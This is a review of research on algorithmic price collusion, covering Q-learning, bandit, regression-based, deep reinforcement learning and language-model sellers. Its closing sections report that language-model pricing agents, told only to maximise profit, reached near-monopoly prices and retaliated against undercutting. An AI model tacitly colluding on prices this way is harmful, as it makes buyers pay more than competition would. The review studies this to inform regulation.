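As a made-up example, suppose both sellers charge 1.78, one cuts its price to 1.62, and the rival responds with 1.54. Under its learned policy, the undercutter would also drop to about 1.54, raise its price slowly and lose money overall. But suppose the undercutter charges 1.66 instead of 1.54, and the rival's table happens to prescribe a price of 1.89 for as long as the undercutter stays at 1.66. The undercutter could then earn about 0.40 in every later round, compared with 0.323 before the cut. Even after a poor second round, its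 total discounted profit would rise by about 20 per cent. A test that returns the undercutter to its learned policy after the first cut would never find this plan.

This explanation reconciles the papers only if the audit's reading of the 2020 method is correct. Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's strategy, a phrase that could also mean the best plan over all future rounds. If it does, the results conflict, and some difference in training or calculation must explain the conflict.

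A real seller could not expect to gain 17.5 per cent, because it would have to know the rival's whole table, and the rival would have to keep using that table while losing customers. The result still bears on why prices stay high. The learned policies deter a single-round undercut followed by a return to normal, but they usually do not deter a more profitable plan. The programs don't find that plan because they explore less as they settle down, and they stop visiting the states where they could discover it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are right about everything that actually happens but may be wrong about everything else.

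### Too slow, and too much alike

Another objection is that firms would never wait for these programs to finish learning, or choose them in the first place. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit earned 165 rounds from now is worth 0.02 per cent of its face value. *Artificial Collusion* calculates that all later profits add less than 0.1 per cent to a seller's discounted total, while the programs need at least 400,000 rounds to settle. In the first 165 rounds, they choose prices at random more than 99 per cent of the time. Any extra profit that matters to the firm therefore comes from picking at random from a list of prices that are mostly above the competitive level. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random choices would earn the sellers less than competition does.

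Part of this objection depends on an odd choice of discount factor. A seller that repriced every five minutes with a factor of 0.95 would value a profit an hour away at about half its amount, and no real firm is so impatient. Den Boer and his co-authors therefore tried higher factors. A factor of 0.999975 makes the relevant period long enough to include the 400,000 rounds, but Q-learning performs poorly with factors so close to 1. In the two-price market, the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the factor approached 1.

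They also asked whether a firm would do better with different software. They chose Exp3, a standard method that favours prices with good past earnings and keeps no record of what the rival charged. With a discount factor of 0.9999, which suits a firm that reprices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 per cent, the sellers' total discounted profits lay at these points between the competitive level (0) and the monopoly level (1):

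| Seller's program | Against Q-learning | Against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever method its rival uses, but both sellers earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. The choice of software is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller has a reason to abandon Q-learning, the method that keeps prices high. At a factor of 0.95, the two methods earn almost the same because neither has time to learn anything useful.

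In the simulations, rivals use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same list of prices, and they start at the same moment. The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026 argues that so much coordination would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. It concludes that competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms unless people use them to run a cartel or program them to collude. This is a strong argument against expecting the 2020 result to appear unchanged in a real market. But it does not extend to faster learning methods, and the paper itself expects that somebody will be able to build an effective colluding algorithm.

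### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues answered some of the early critics in their 2023 paper. They call collusion *genuine* if sellers keep prices high because cutting them would bring retaliation, and *spurious* if sellers overlook a chance to earn more. They accept that learning programs can produce both kinds, and argue that the way a program explores largely determines which kind it produces.

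Some programs start by greatly overestimating the profit from every price, and try each price until its results fall short of the estimate. In the 2023 simulations, such programs reached high prices even when they had no memory or gave future profits almost no weight, and they did not punish forced undercuts. Programs that explored at random, as in 2020, charged high prices only when they had a memory and gave weight to future profits. In those cases, forced undercuts set off a price war.

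The best remaining evidence for the 2020 interpretation is that the programs competed when they were set to be impatient, as theory predicts. The 2026 audit kept the discount factor at 0.95, so it did not directly test an alternative explanation for this result. The price wars are weaker evidence because the dispute is about how to interpret them.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows theoretically that Q-learning can reach high prices either through policies that reward and punish or through "naive collusion", which involves no punishment and is generally not an equilibrium. The programs in the 2020 market seem to fall between the two. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call their deterrence incomplete because it is genuine against a one-round undercut but spurious against the best available plan. This description fits the evidence better than "genuine" or "spurious" alone, though it rests on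 one market and one simple learning method.

### What the dispute changes for buyers and regulators

Whichever side is right, buyers in the replicated market pay about 20 per cent more than the competitive price. The size of the harm depends on the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offered 100 prices instead of 15, the index fell to 0.24, which corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the 2020 test with 100 prices. Their fixed training time may explain much of the gap, since two million rounds allow only about two visits to each of the table's million entries. Even with 200 prices to choose from, the agents kept prices above the competitive level.

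The explanation matters more for remedies. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts that the programs punish undercutting, and treats each pair's policies as an implicit penal code, with one path for cooperation and another for punishing each seller that departs from it. It proposes to detect and remove the punishments so that they no longer sustain high prices. If prices are high mainly because the programs don't try profitable alternatives, removing the punishments might change little, since the programs would still have to discover that they could now undercut safely. In a conference talk, Lambin argued that mistaking such patterns for genuine collusion had already led to misguided policy recommendations, and called for more straightforward measures against high prices.

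The audit suggests breaking up established pairs, for example through new entrants or by making firms retrain their software. This would work immediately against programs with frozen policies. Programs that keep learning would probably restore high prices, as the rematched pairs did in 2020 after tens of thousands of rounds, so a regulator would have to repeat the disruption.

Pair-specific behaviour also complicates the proposal that authorities obtain and test pricing programs. An agency that ran one firm's program against unfamiliar opponents might see nearly competitive prices, even if the program and its actual rival were charging far more in the market. The agency would need to test the rivals' programs together.

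Checking what information a program uses would not be enough either. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can sustain high prices without reacting to the rival, through "self-punishment", in which a seller's own policy leaves it worse off after it undercuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that limiting each program's state to its own last price made collusion carry over to new rivals. A ban on using rivals' prices could therefore leave high prices in place and make them less dependent on who the rival is.

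## High prices from learners that cannot threaten

Two sellers can end up charging the monopoly price even if neither sees the other's prices, remembers them or plans beyond the current round. Suppose that neither has any costs and that each sells

sales = 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

A seller then earns the most by charging a quarter of the sum of 10 and its rival's price. If the rival charges 5, for example, the seller's best price is 15/4 = 3.75. The competitive price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5.

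Suppose each seller estimates demand by fitting a straight line to its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rival. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that raised its price by 1 lost 2 units because of its own increase and gained 1 because its rival's price also rose by 1. The fitted line is therefore sales = 10 − own price, and the most profitable price on that line is 5, which is the monopoly price.

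| Own price | Rival's price | Profit the seller expects | Profit it would really earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 23.4 | 28.1 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

At a price of 5, the line predicts sales correctly, so the seller has no evidence of a mistake. According to the line, a cut to 3.75 would lower the seller's profit, but it would actually raise profit by an eighth. This is omitted-variable bias, in which the seller attributes to its own price an effect that comes partly from a variable it left out.

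The bias depends on how closely the prices have moved together. Suppose that in the data the rival's price moved by k, on average, whenever the seller's own price moved by 1. The seller then estimates that it will sell 2 − k fewer units if it raises its price by 1, and two such sellers settle at a price of 10/(3 − k). This is 3.33 if k is 0, 4 if k is 0.5, and 5 if k is 1. Prices therefore end up high only if something makes the independently chosen prices move together.

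### How early prices shape later ones

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied two sellers that repeatedly refit such a line and charge whatever price looks best. They found that the long-run price could be below, at or above the competitive one, depending on the first few prices.

In the worked example, the sellers' early prices determine whether they end up above or below the competitive price. If both charge 4 in one round and 6 in the next, they sell 6 and then 4 units, estimate demand as 10 − own price, and charge 5 from then on. If instead one charges 2 while the other charges 3, and they then swap prices, each sells 9 units at a price of 2 and 6 units at a price of 3, estimates demand as 15 − 3 × own price, and charges 2.5. Both then sell 7.5 units, which matches their estimates, so they stay below the competitive price indefinitely.

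Cooper and colleagues proved their result by constructing a suitable starting history for each target price. This shows which prices can last but not which ones to expect, as Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) point out in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*. In their own model, each seller first tries random prices around some average, independently of its rivals, and then charges the price that looks best. They prove that prices end up above the competitive level if every seller's early average was above its best response to the others' averages, or if every seller's was below it.

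Suppose both sellers in the example try prices around 4. Their early prices are unrelated, so their first estimates of demand are about right, and both cut their price to the best response of 3.5. Because they cut at the same time, their prices become correlated in the data, and demand looks less sensitive to price than it is. Once k reaches 0.5, a price of 4 looks best again, and the sellers settle there.

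If they experiment around 3 instead, the best response is 3.25, so both raise their prices. The joint increase makes demand look less sensitive to price, which leads to further joint increases until prices reach 5, higher than where they end when the sellers start at a higher price. These exact end points hold when the early experiments are small and the sellers keep estimating for a long time. Larger experiments bring the final prices closer to the competitive price, because they give each seller more price changes that are unrelated to its rival's.

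The starting conditions are not rare. With the demand used in the example, the proof covers at least 37.5 per cent of cases if two sellers' early average prices fall at random in a band around the competitive price. When Baek and colleagues add sellers whose averages lie between the first two, the figure rises towards 43 per cent.

They also simulated apartment rents in Greater Boston, using 801 representative homes, each treated as a separate seller. Monopoly rents would be about 25 per cent above competitive ones. After 50 rounds of random prices and 450 of estimation, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting points they tried. Rents were already too high after five rounds of estimation, whereas the Q-learning programs of the 2020 experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. The simulation does not show that Boston landlords overcharge, because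 it uses actual rents as the competitive benchmark.

### Experiments that never stop

The sellers in that model stop experimenting once they begin to optimise. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers that keep adding a random amount to every price. If these random amounts shrink over time, prices can settle at many levels, depending on chance. In simulations with two sellers, prices mostly ended above the competitive level when both sellers' random amounts shrank at the same rate. When the rates differed, prices clustered around the competitive level and nearly collusive prices no longer occurred.

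If the random amounts do not shrink, prices converge to the competitive level. The joint movements die out as prices settle, but the unrelated random movements continue and eventually make up most of the variation in the data, so k falls to zero. The proof requires the experiments to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices. The simulated markets violated this condition by a factor of 10 to 100 and still converged.

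Experimenting with prices forever costs sellers money, but Wu and Zeevi find that competition gives them a reason to do it. The seller whose prices vary most learns the true effect of its own price and can respond optimally to its rivals. The others generally continue to earn less in each round than they would with their best response. Each seller therefore wants to experiment more than its rivals.

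Wu and Zeevi also compare sellers that ignore their rivals' prices with *informed* sellers, which include those prices when they estimate demand. Informed sellers earn the competitive profit in the long run, while sellers that ignore their rivals earn less because they have to keep experimenting. A seller therefore does better by including rivals' prices, whatever the others do, and Wu and Zeevi regard high prices in these markets as "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

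This ranking assumes that the contest has already made sellers that ignore their rivals keep experimenting forever. In the worked example, two sellers stuck at a price of 5 earn 25 each, compared with 22.2 under competition. If one of them corrected its demand estimate, it could earn up to 28.1 at first. But if its rival's data then changed too and the market moved to the competitive price, it would earn less than before. A firm that foresaw this might prefer to leave its software unchanged.

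### Programs that run the same experiment

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, raise the same possibility, that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified". Their sellers use *bandit* algorithms instead of estimating a demand curve. These algorithms treat each price like a slot machine with an unknown average payout, and alternate between the best price so far and prices they have tried too little. To support the assumption that sellers ignore their rivals, Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4 per cent of sellers of Amazon's best-selling products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

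The bandit program scores each price by the average profit it has earned so far plus a bonus. In the basic version the bonus is √(2 ln t/n), where t is the number of rounds played and n is the number of times the program has charged that price. The program tries every price once, then always picks the one with the highest score. A monopolist using this method would eventually find its most profitable price, and two competitors using it may also find the monopoly price.

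To see why, suppose the sellers in the worked example can choose only between 3.33 and 5. Each earns 22.2 if both charge the low price and 25 if both charge the high one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 27.8 and the more expensive one 16.7. Suppose seller 1 starts low and seller 2 starts high. In the second round each tries the other price, so they swap. Both now have the same record, 27.8 for the low price and 16.7 for the high one, and since they follow the same rule, they make the same choice in every later round. Neither undercuts the other again, so from then on each earns 22.2 at the low price and 25 at the high one, and both eventually settle on the high price.

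Random swings in demand break this symmetry. Hansen and colleagues simulated two sellers with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. In the last 1,000 of two million rounds, the sellers charged about 0.40 when random errors were much larger than the profits, and about 0.80 when the errors were small. Their prices ended within a cent of each other in 3 per cent of runs with large errors and 69 per cent of runs with small ones.

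Two further tests support the explanation, and their results held at every level of noise. When both programs instead picked a random price in 1 per cent of rounds, and otherwise the price with the best average profit, they reached the competitive price. When one seller matched the other's price, they reached the monopoly price. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a range of bandit algorithms, finding that high prices are common but depend heavily on how much randomness the programs use. The mechanism is therefore most plausible where rivals run the same software, start with similar records and face steady demand.

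### Outdated estimates

Programs that experiment at random can still become linked through their errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows this for Q-learning programs with no memory of past play. In the paper's game, two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, both get $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player always does better by keeping the money, just as a seller does better by undercutting in a single round of price competition.

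The programs nevertheless invest most of the time, in cycles:

1. While both invest, each occasionally keeps its money at random and gets $3.80. Its estimate for keeping rises until it looks better than investing.
2. One program switches. The other now gets only $1.80 from investing, so it soon switches too.
3. Both now get $2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly.
4. They rarely try investing during this phase, so their estimates for it still reflect the good results of the time when both invested. Both return to investing.

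A retaliating program would behave much like this, but these programs have no record of each other's actions. The authors call the link between the two sets of errors *spontaneous coupling*. It arises because a program learns quickly about the action it is taking and slowly about the other one. More exploration evens out the learning speeds, but with g = 1.8 the programs would have to act at random about two-thirds of the time to rule out the cooperative outcome, and researchers usually set that rate at 10 per cent or less. The exact threshold assumes that both programs start with identical estimates. Simulations without that assumption behave chaotically but show a similar amount of cooperation.

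A program can avoid this problem by updating its estimates for all actions at the same speed. After each round, it can work out what every other action would have earned, given what its rivals did, and revise all its estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such a program learns the action that is always best for it, if there is one, whatever learning methods its rivals use.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, had found the same contrast by simulating price competition. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, buyers will pay up to 10, and the cheaper seller gets the whole market. The programs that set the prices give no weight to future profits. The simulation starts all of their profit estimates too high so that they try many prices.

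Suppose both programs charge 8 and split the market, earning 3 each. A program that updates its profit estimate only for the price it charged may have tried 7.9 when its rival was cheaper, earned nothing, and given that price a low estimate. It then has no reason to try 7.9 again. A program that also calculates what other prices would have earned finds that 7.9 would have brought in 5.9, so it undercuts its rival. Two programs of this second kind soon reached the competitive price, just above 2. Two of the first kind settled far above cost, in some settings close to the monopoly price. With five sellers, the high prices largely disappeared.

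Prices can fall even when programs lack full information about demand. Asker and colleagues gave programs only the rule that a lower price never reduces sales. A program that sold one unit at 7 can then infer that it would have sold at least one at 6, and can correct an estimate for 6 that is too low. Adding this rule lowered prices far more than random experiments did.

The limited effect of random experiments seems to conflict with the findings of Hansen and colleagues, whose programs needed to pick a random price in only 1 per cent of rounds. Differences in the set-ups could explain this. Hansen's programs averaged all their past results and experimented for two million rounds, whereas Asker and colleagues stopped the experiments after twice as long as programs without experiments took to settle. Banchio and Mantegazza's programs never stop experimenting, but they keep overwriting old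 results with new ones, so their errors can return. Random experiments help if they continue and the program keeps their results.

When Asker and colleagues gave the programs a memory and some weight on future profits, prices rose above the competitive level even when the programs updated their estimates for every price. They stayed well below the prices of programs that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. The threat of lower profits after undercutting explains part of the increase, but a significant part also appears when programs cannot base their prices on past ones, so that part has nothing to do with punishment. The programs in the 2020 experiment also updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. Errors from this kind of updating may therefore have contributed to their high prices, which would fit the incomplete deterrence that Lopes de Moraes and De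 Losso found.

### High prices with nobody making a mistake

In all these cases, at least one seller could earn more, at least for a while, if it understood its market better. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which neither seller can earn appreciably more and neither threatens the other.

In the model, two sellers with no costs offer identical products. One buyer will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero. Seller 1 uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which guarantees that over a long period it earns on average at least as much as it would have earned with the best fixed price, given what its rival actually charged. Many standard learning methods carry this guarantee. Seller 2 knows that Seller 1 uses such an algorithm and sets its prices accordingly.

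Seller 2 can keep prices high without trying to optimise. Suppose it draws a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, regardless of what seller 1 does. If seller 1 charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so seller 1's algorithm learns to charge about 0.5 and earns an average of 0.25 per round. Seller 2 makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 0.5, and earns an average of 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

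Seller 2 can raise the price further by drawing its random prices from a better distribution, in which the price exceeds p with probability 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1. Seller 1 then earns about 0.37 whatever it charges in that range, because a lower price wins more sales but earns correspondingly less on each. With a slight adjustment, seller 2 can make a price near 1 the best choice for seller 1. Seller 1 settles on that price and makes the sale in the 37 per cent of rounds in which seller 2 charges the top price. Seller 2 makes the sale in the other rounds and also earns about 0.37. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, or three-quarters of the monopoly price.

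The figure of 0.74 comes from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices. The general proof covers any number of prices, but it guarantees only that seller 2 can earn about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit.

Seller 2's prices do not depend on anything seller 1 does, so they cannot contain a threat. Seller 1's algorithm is designed only to increase its own profit. A stronger guarantee, called *no swap regret*, means that seller 1 also could not have gained by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it used that price. If seller 1's algorithm has this guarantee, the two sellers' algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium among all possible pricing algorithms. Seller 1 already works out what other prices would have earned, which restored competition in Asker and colleagues' market, so one seller with a good learning method is not enough to keep prices competitive.

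If both sellers have the stronger guarantee, prices do become competitive, and some economists and computer scientists have proposed legal tests based on this result. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same for two sellers that use *mean-based* no-regret algorithms, which favour the prices that would have done best against the rival's average past behaviour. Their upper bound on the number of rounds this takes is roughly n^(3n), where n is the number of prices. For 20 prices that is about 10^78 rounds, so the bound gives little indication of how long it would actually take.

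### Whether to call it collusion

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include their equilibrium. It is not genuine collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, because nobody retaliates, and it is not spurious either, because nobody makes a mistake.

In this example, seller 2 prefers to charge high prices because seller 1's algorithm would respond to a permanent price cut by lowering its own price. This would count as tacit collusion under a broad definition. But seller 1 would lower its price because that would be more profitable under the new conditions, just as a firm in a competitive market does when a rival becomes cheaper. A rule against such reactions would therefore forbid ordinary competition.

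Researchers disagree about whether to call high prices collusion when they result from learners' mistakes. Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because an observer could not tell its results from those of firms that punish each other but see each other's actions imperfectly. *The Illusion of Collusion* uses the term "naive algorithmic collusion". Wu and Zeevi reject the word "collusion" for their market because better learning would remove the high prices. Their usage separates high prices caused by mistakes from those sustained by threats, and the two need different remedies. Banning threats or hiding rivals' prices would not affect sellers that make no threats and already ignore those prices. Seeing rivals' prices would push prices down for most of the learners described here, because it would show them what they could gain by undercutting. In Stigler's theory,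 by contrast, sellers that see each other's prices find it easier to collude.

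## Deep reinforcement learning and language models as sellers

Most of the learning programs described so far keep a separate estimate for each price they can charge, which makes them slow and limits them to a short list of prices. Firms have better tools, such as deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the separate estimates with a neural network. Alibaba has tested this method for pricing in large field experiments, according to *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025). Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024).

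### From a table to a network

In a Q-learning table, a result at one price does not change the entry for the next price. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the last round's prices as input and returns an estimate for each price the seller could charge next. After each result, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Every estimate depends on the same weights, so the estimates for similar prices and situations change too. Deng and colleagues' networks have about 5,300 weights, more than the 3,375 entries in the 2020 table, so any gain in speed comes from sharing experience between situations, not from having fewer numbers to learn.

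Three methods recur in the pricing studies. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the value of each price, as Q-learning does, but stores past rounds and learns from random samples of them. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of charging each price, and keeps each adjustment small. *Soft actor-critic* trains one network to estimate values and another to choose any price within a range. It rewards the second network for staying partly random, so that it keeps exploring.

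### Lower prices, but not reliably

Deng and colleagues let pairs of identical programs compete in three markets, with 15 possible prices and 20 runs for each method. These are the approximate profit gains over the last 10,000 rounds:

| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiated products, as in 2020 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

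The deep methods came closer to competition than Q-learning did in every market, although limited capacity removed much of the difference. They also had less time to learn to collude, since they trained for 100,000 rounds while Q-learning trained for a million.

In another test, the researchers froze trained Q-learning programs and matched them with new DQN or PPO programs. The frozen programs kept charging about 1.75 to 1.80, while the new ones learned to charge about 1.60. At prices of 1.80 and 1.60, the demand formula gives the new program a profit of 0.363 per round, more than its share of the monopoly profit, and the frozen program 0.218, slightly less than it would earn under competition. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had calculated that a rival could profitably exploit trained Q-learning policies. In this test, an ordinary learning program learned to do so without access to the rival's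 Q-table, though a rival that was still learning might have responded.

Deng and colleagues also argue that mixing different deep methods makes collusion less likely, but their results only partly support this. In one of two set-ups in the differentiated market, the PPO program stayed near the competitive price while the DQN program raised its price towards the monopoly level.

The evidence on PPO conflicts. Frick found that PPO reached profit gains above 80 per cent in the 2020 market within about 5,000 rounds, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that PPO moved towards the competitive price in five of seven pairings when products were identical. Frick's programs could choose any price in a range, while those of Deng and colleagues could choose from only 15 prices, which may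 explain part of the gap. Knowing which method a seller uses is not enough to predict its prices.

Frick's main experiment used soft actor-critic, with 100 pairs of programs and 50,000 rounds of training. The programs maximised average profit per round, which avoids the discount factor that made sellers implausibly impatient in the Q-learning experiments. Profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final profit gains ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and averaged about 30 per cent. Under Frick's benchmark, random pricing yields a gain of 40 per cent, so profits alone do not show that the programs learned to collude.

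When Frick forced one program to undercut for a round, the undercut lost money in 36 per cent of tests. In those cases the rival cut its price for one round, and both sellers then gradually returned to their old prices. However, undercutting had lost money in 41 per cent of tests after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from it. When undercutting was profitable, it typically raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent.

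When Frick repeated the unprofitable undercuts for five rounds, 83 per cent of them still lost money. This test is harder to pass than a single undercut, but easier than a search for the best plan over all future rounds, a test that most Q-learning programs fail. In one run that Frick maps in detail, the programs returned to their usual prices after small departures but settled permanently near the competitive price after larger ones.

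Training is much faster than with Q-learning, but 50,000 rounds still take about six months if sellers reprice every five minutes, and nearly six years if they reprice every hour.

### Limited stock and a deadline

Airlines have to sell a fixed number of seats before departure, and in theory this deadline rules out collusion. In the last round, neither seller can punish the other for undercutting, so both compete. A seller that expects competition in the last round loses nothing by undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

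In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) tested this with two airlines that sell tickets for the same route over 20 rounds. Each round brings 1,000 potential customers, and each airline has enough seats for an average of 440 per round. The seat limit raises the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.69, because an airline short of seats gains little by attracting more customers. The monopoly price remains 1.93.

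The programs still learned to keep prices up. Their collusion index, which resembles the profit gain but is lower when the sellers share the gain unequally, reached 0.43 for PPO after 1,000 sales periods and 0.23 for DQN after 50,000. Both kinds of program competed at first, then raised their prices together as random exploration faded. Within a single sales period, the DQN programs raised prices gradually and cut them near the deadline. They had learned to undercut when nobody could punish it, but not to undercut from the start, which is where the same logic leads when worked backward from the deadline.

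The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the 2020 experiment. When Friedrich and colleagues forced a DQN program to undercut in round 1 or round 9, its rival reacted only slightly. The undercutter broke even over the whole sales period, and the rival lost 0.2 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues describe a reward-punishment scheme because the learned policies prescribe lower prices after a rival's undercut, but a response that lets the undercutter break even does little to deter undercutting.

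Longer sales periods led to more collusion, as expected if sellers need time to punish, and smaller stocks led to less. Storing more past rounds also made DQN more collusive. This is hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' explanation for DQN's low prices, that learning from random samples of the past prevents high prices from stabilising. Training time may matter more. Friedrich and colleagues trained DQN for a million rounds in total, ten times as long as Deng and colleagues did, and prices rose only after an initial period of competition.

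Developers often speed up training by running several copies of a market in parallel and pooling the results. When Friedrich and colleagues did this, each program's learning targets became less stable, and the programs competed instead of colluding.

### Sellers that reprice at different times

Apart from Klein's, nearly all these simulations have the sellers set prices simultaneously. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) returns to table-based Q-learning to isolate the effect of timing. Each seller reprices at random moments, and whenever one does, the other reprices at the same time with probability q. At q = 1 they always reprice together, as in the 2020 simulations, and at q = 0 they never do.

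Programs with no memory priced competitively at q = 0. The spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe needs both programs to return to the high price at the same time. If only one can move, it raises its price while its rival's stays low, loses customers and learns to lower its price again. When Conjeaud and colleagues let the programs in a two-price version learn together for 100,000 updates and then staggered their timing, the phases of high prices soon disappeared.

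For programs with a memory, the result depended on what information they received about their rival's price. In one version, each program received only the average price its rival had charged since the program's own last update. At q = 0, these programs earned barely more than programs playing at random, and the researchers found hardly any punishment. In the other version, each program received its rival's current price. Profits stayed high at every value of q, and the programs still punished undercuts.

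The second version is closer to online retail, where sellers can look up each other's current prices, so differences in timing probably do little to protect buyers there. It also fits Klein's results, in which sellers see each other's current prices too. The experiment is small, with ten runs for each value of q.

Deng and colleagues also varied which past prices Q-learning programs received. When programs received only their own past prices, prices stayed close to the competitive level with a memory of one or two rounds but rose with a memory of three.

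### Language models told to maximise profit

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a large body of writing, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. A firm can use one as a seller by writing an instruction, called a prompt, adding recent prices and sales as text, and asking for a price. The model's weights stay fixed while it sets prices, and its prices change because the text it receives changes from round to round.

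Fish and colleagues, who circulated their first results in January 2024, put two such sellers into the 2020 market. Each seller saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales, and the short plans and insights it had written in earlier rounds. The prompt told each seller in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. It did not supply the demand formula, suggest retaliation, warn against price wars or reveal that the rival was a program. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4 after checking how well candidate models priced as monopolists. Each session lasted 300 rounds, and the researchers measured prices mainly over the last 50.

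The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt, which differed by a few lines. One version repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine its profitability. The other encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The first version led to higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. Neither version mentioned collusion, so a check for forbidden instructions would not flag either one.

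Fish and colleagues found similar results when they added noise, made demand unequal, paired different pricing algorithms or replaced GPT-4 with the much more capable GPT-5.2. Prices also followed a pattern resembling a reward-punishment scheme. After a rival charged a low price, a seller tended to charge less for several rounds, with the reduction shrinking over time. This response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices.

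Language models don't need the long joint training that makes Q-learning impractical for a firm. They also start with general knowledge of markets and pricing, which may help them coordinate with a rival they have not faced before. When trained Q-learning programs faced new rivals, their high prices mostly disappeared, whereas two language models can raise prices in their first session together. Nobody has traced the models' tendency to avoid price wars to particular texts in their training data.

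Other models behave differently. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the competitive price in over 98 per cent of rounds. Most of the open-source models stayed below that price, and under one prompt Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost in most rounds of most runs. Such low prices are better evidence of weak pricing ability than of healthy competition.

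### Markets that mix models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports experiments in which four sellers use models from up to four companies. Lee took each company's cheapest model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), kept its reasoning to a minimum, and used a shortened version of the prompt that had led to the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Each combination of models competed in 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds.

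| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
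| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had a negative profit gain because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market, not because they competed. The high prices hurt sellers as well as buyers, so a regulator that looked only at profits would miss the overpricing.

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before either had seen any market data. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing. Because Gemini starts and stops at higher prices, it tends to raise prices in any market it joins. This account is plausible but not established,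 since no effect for a particular pair of models remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of tests.

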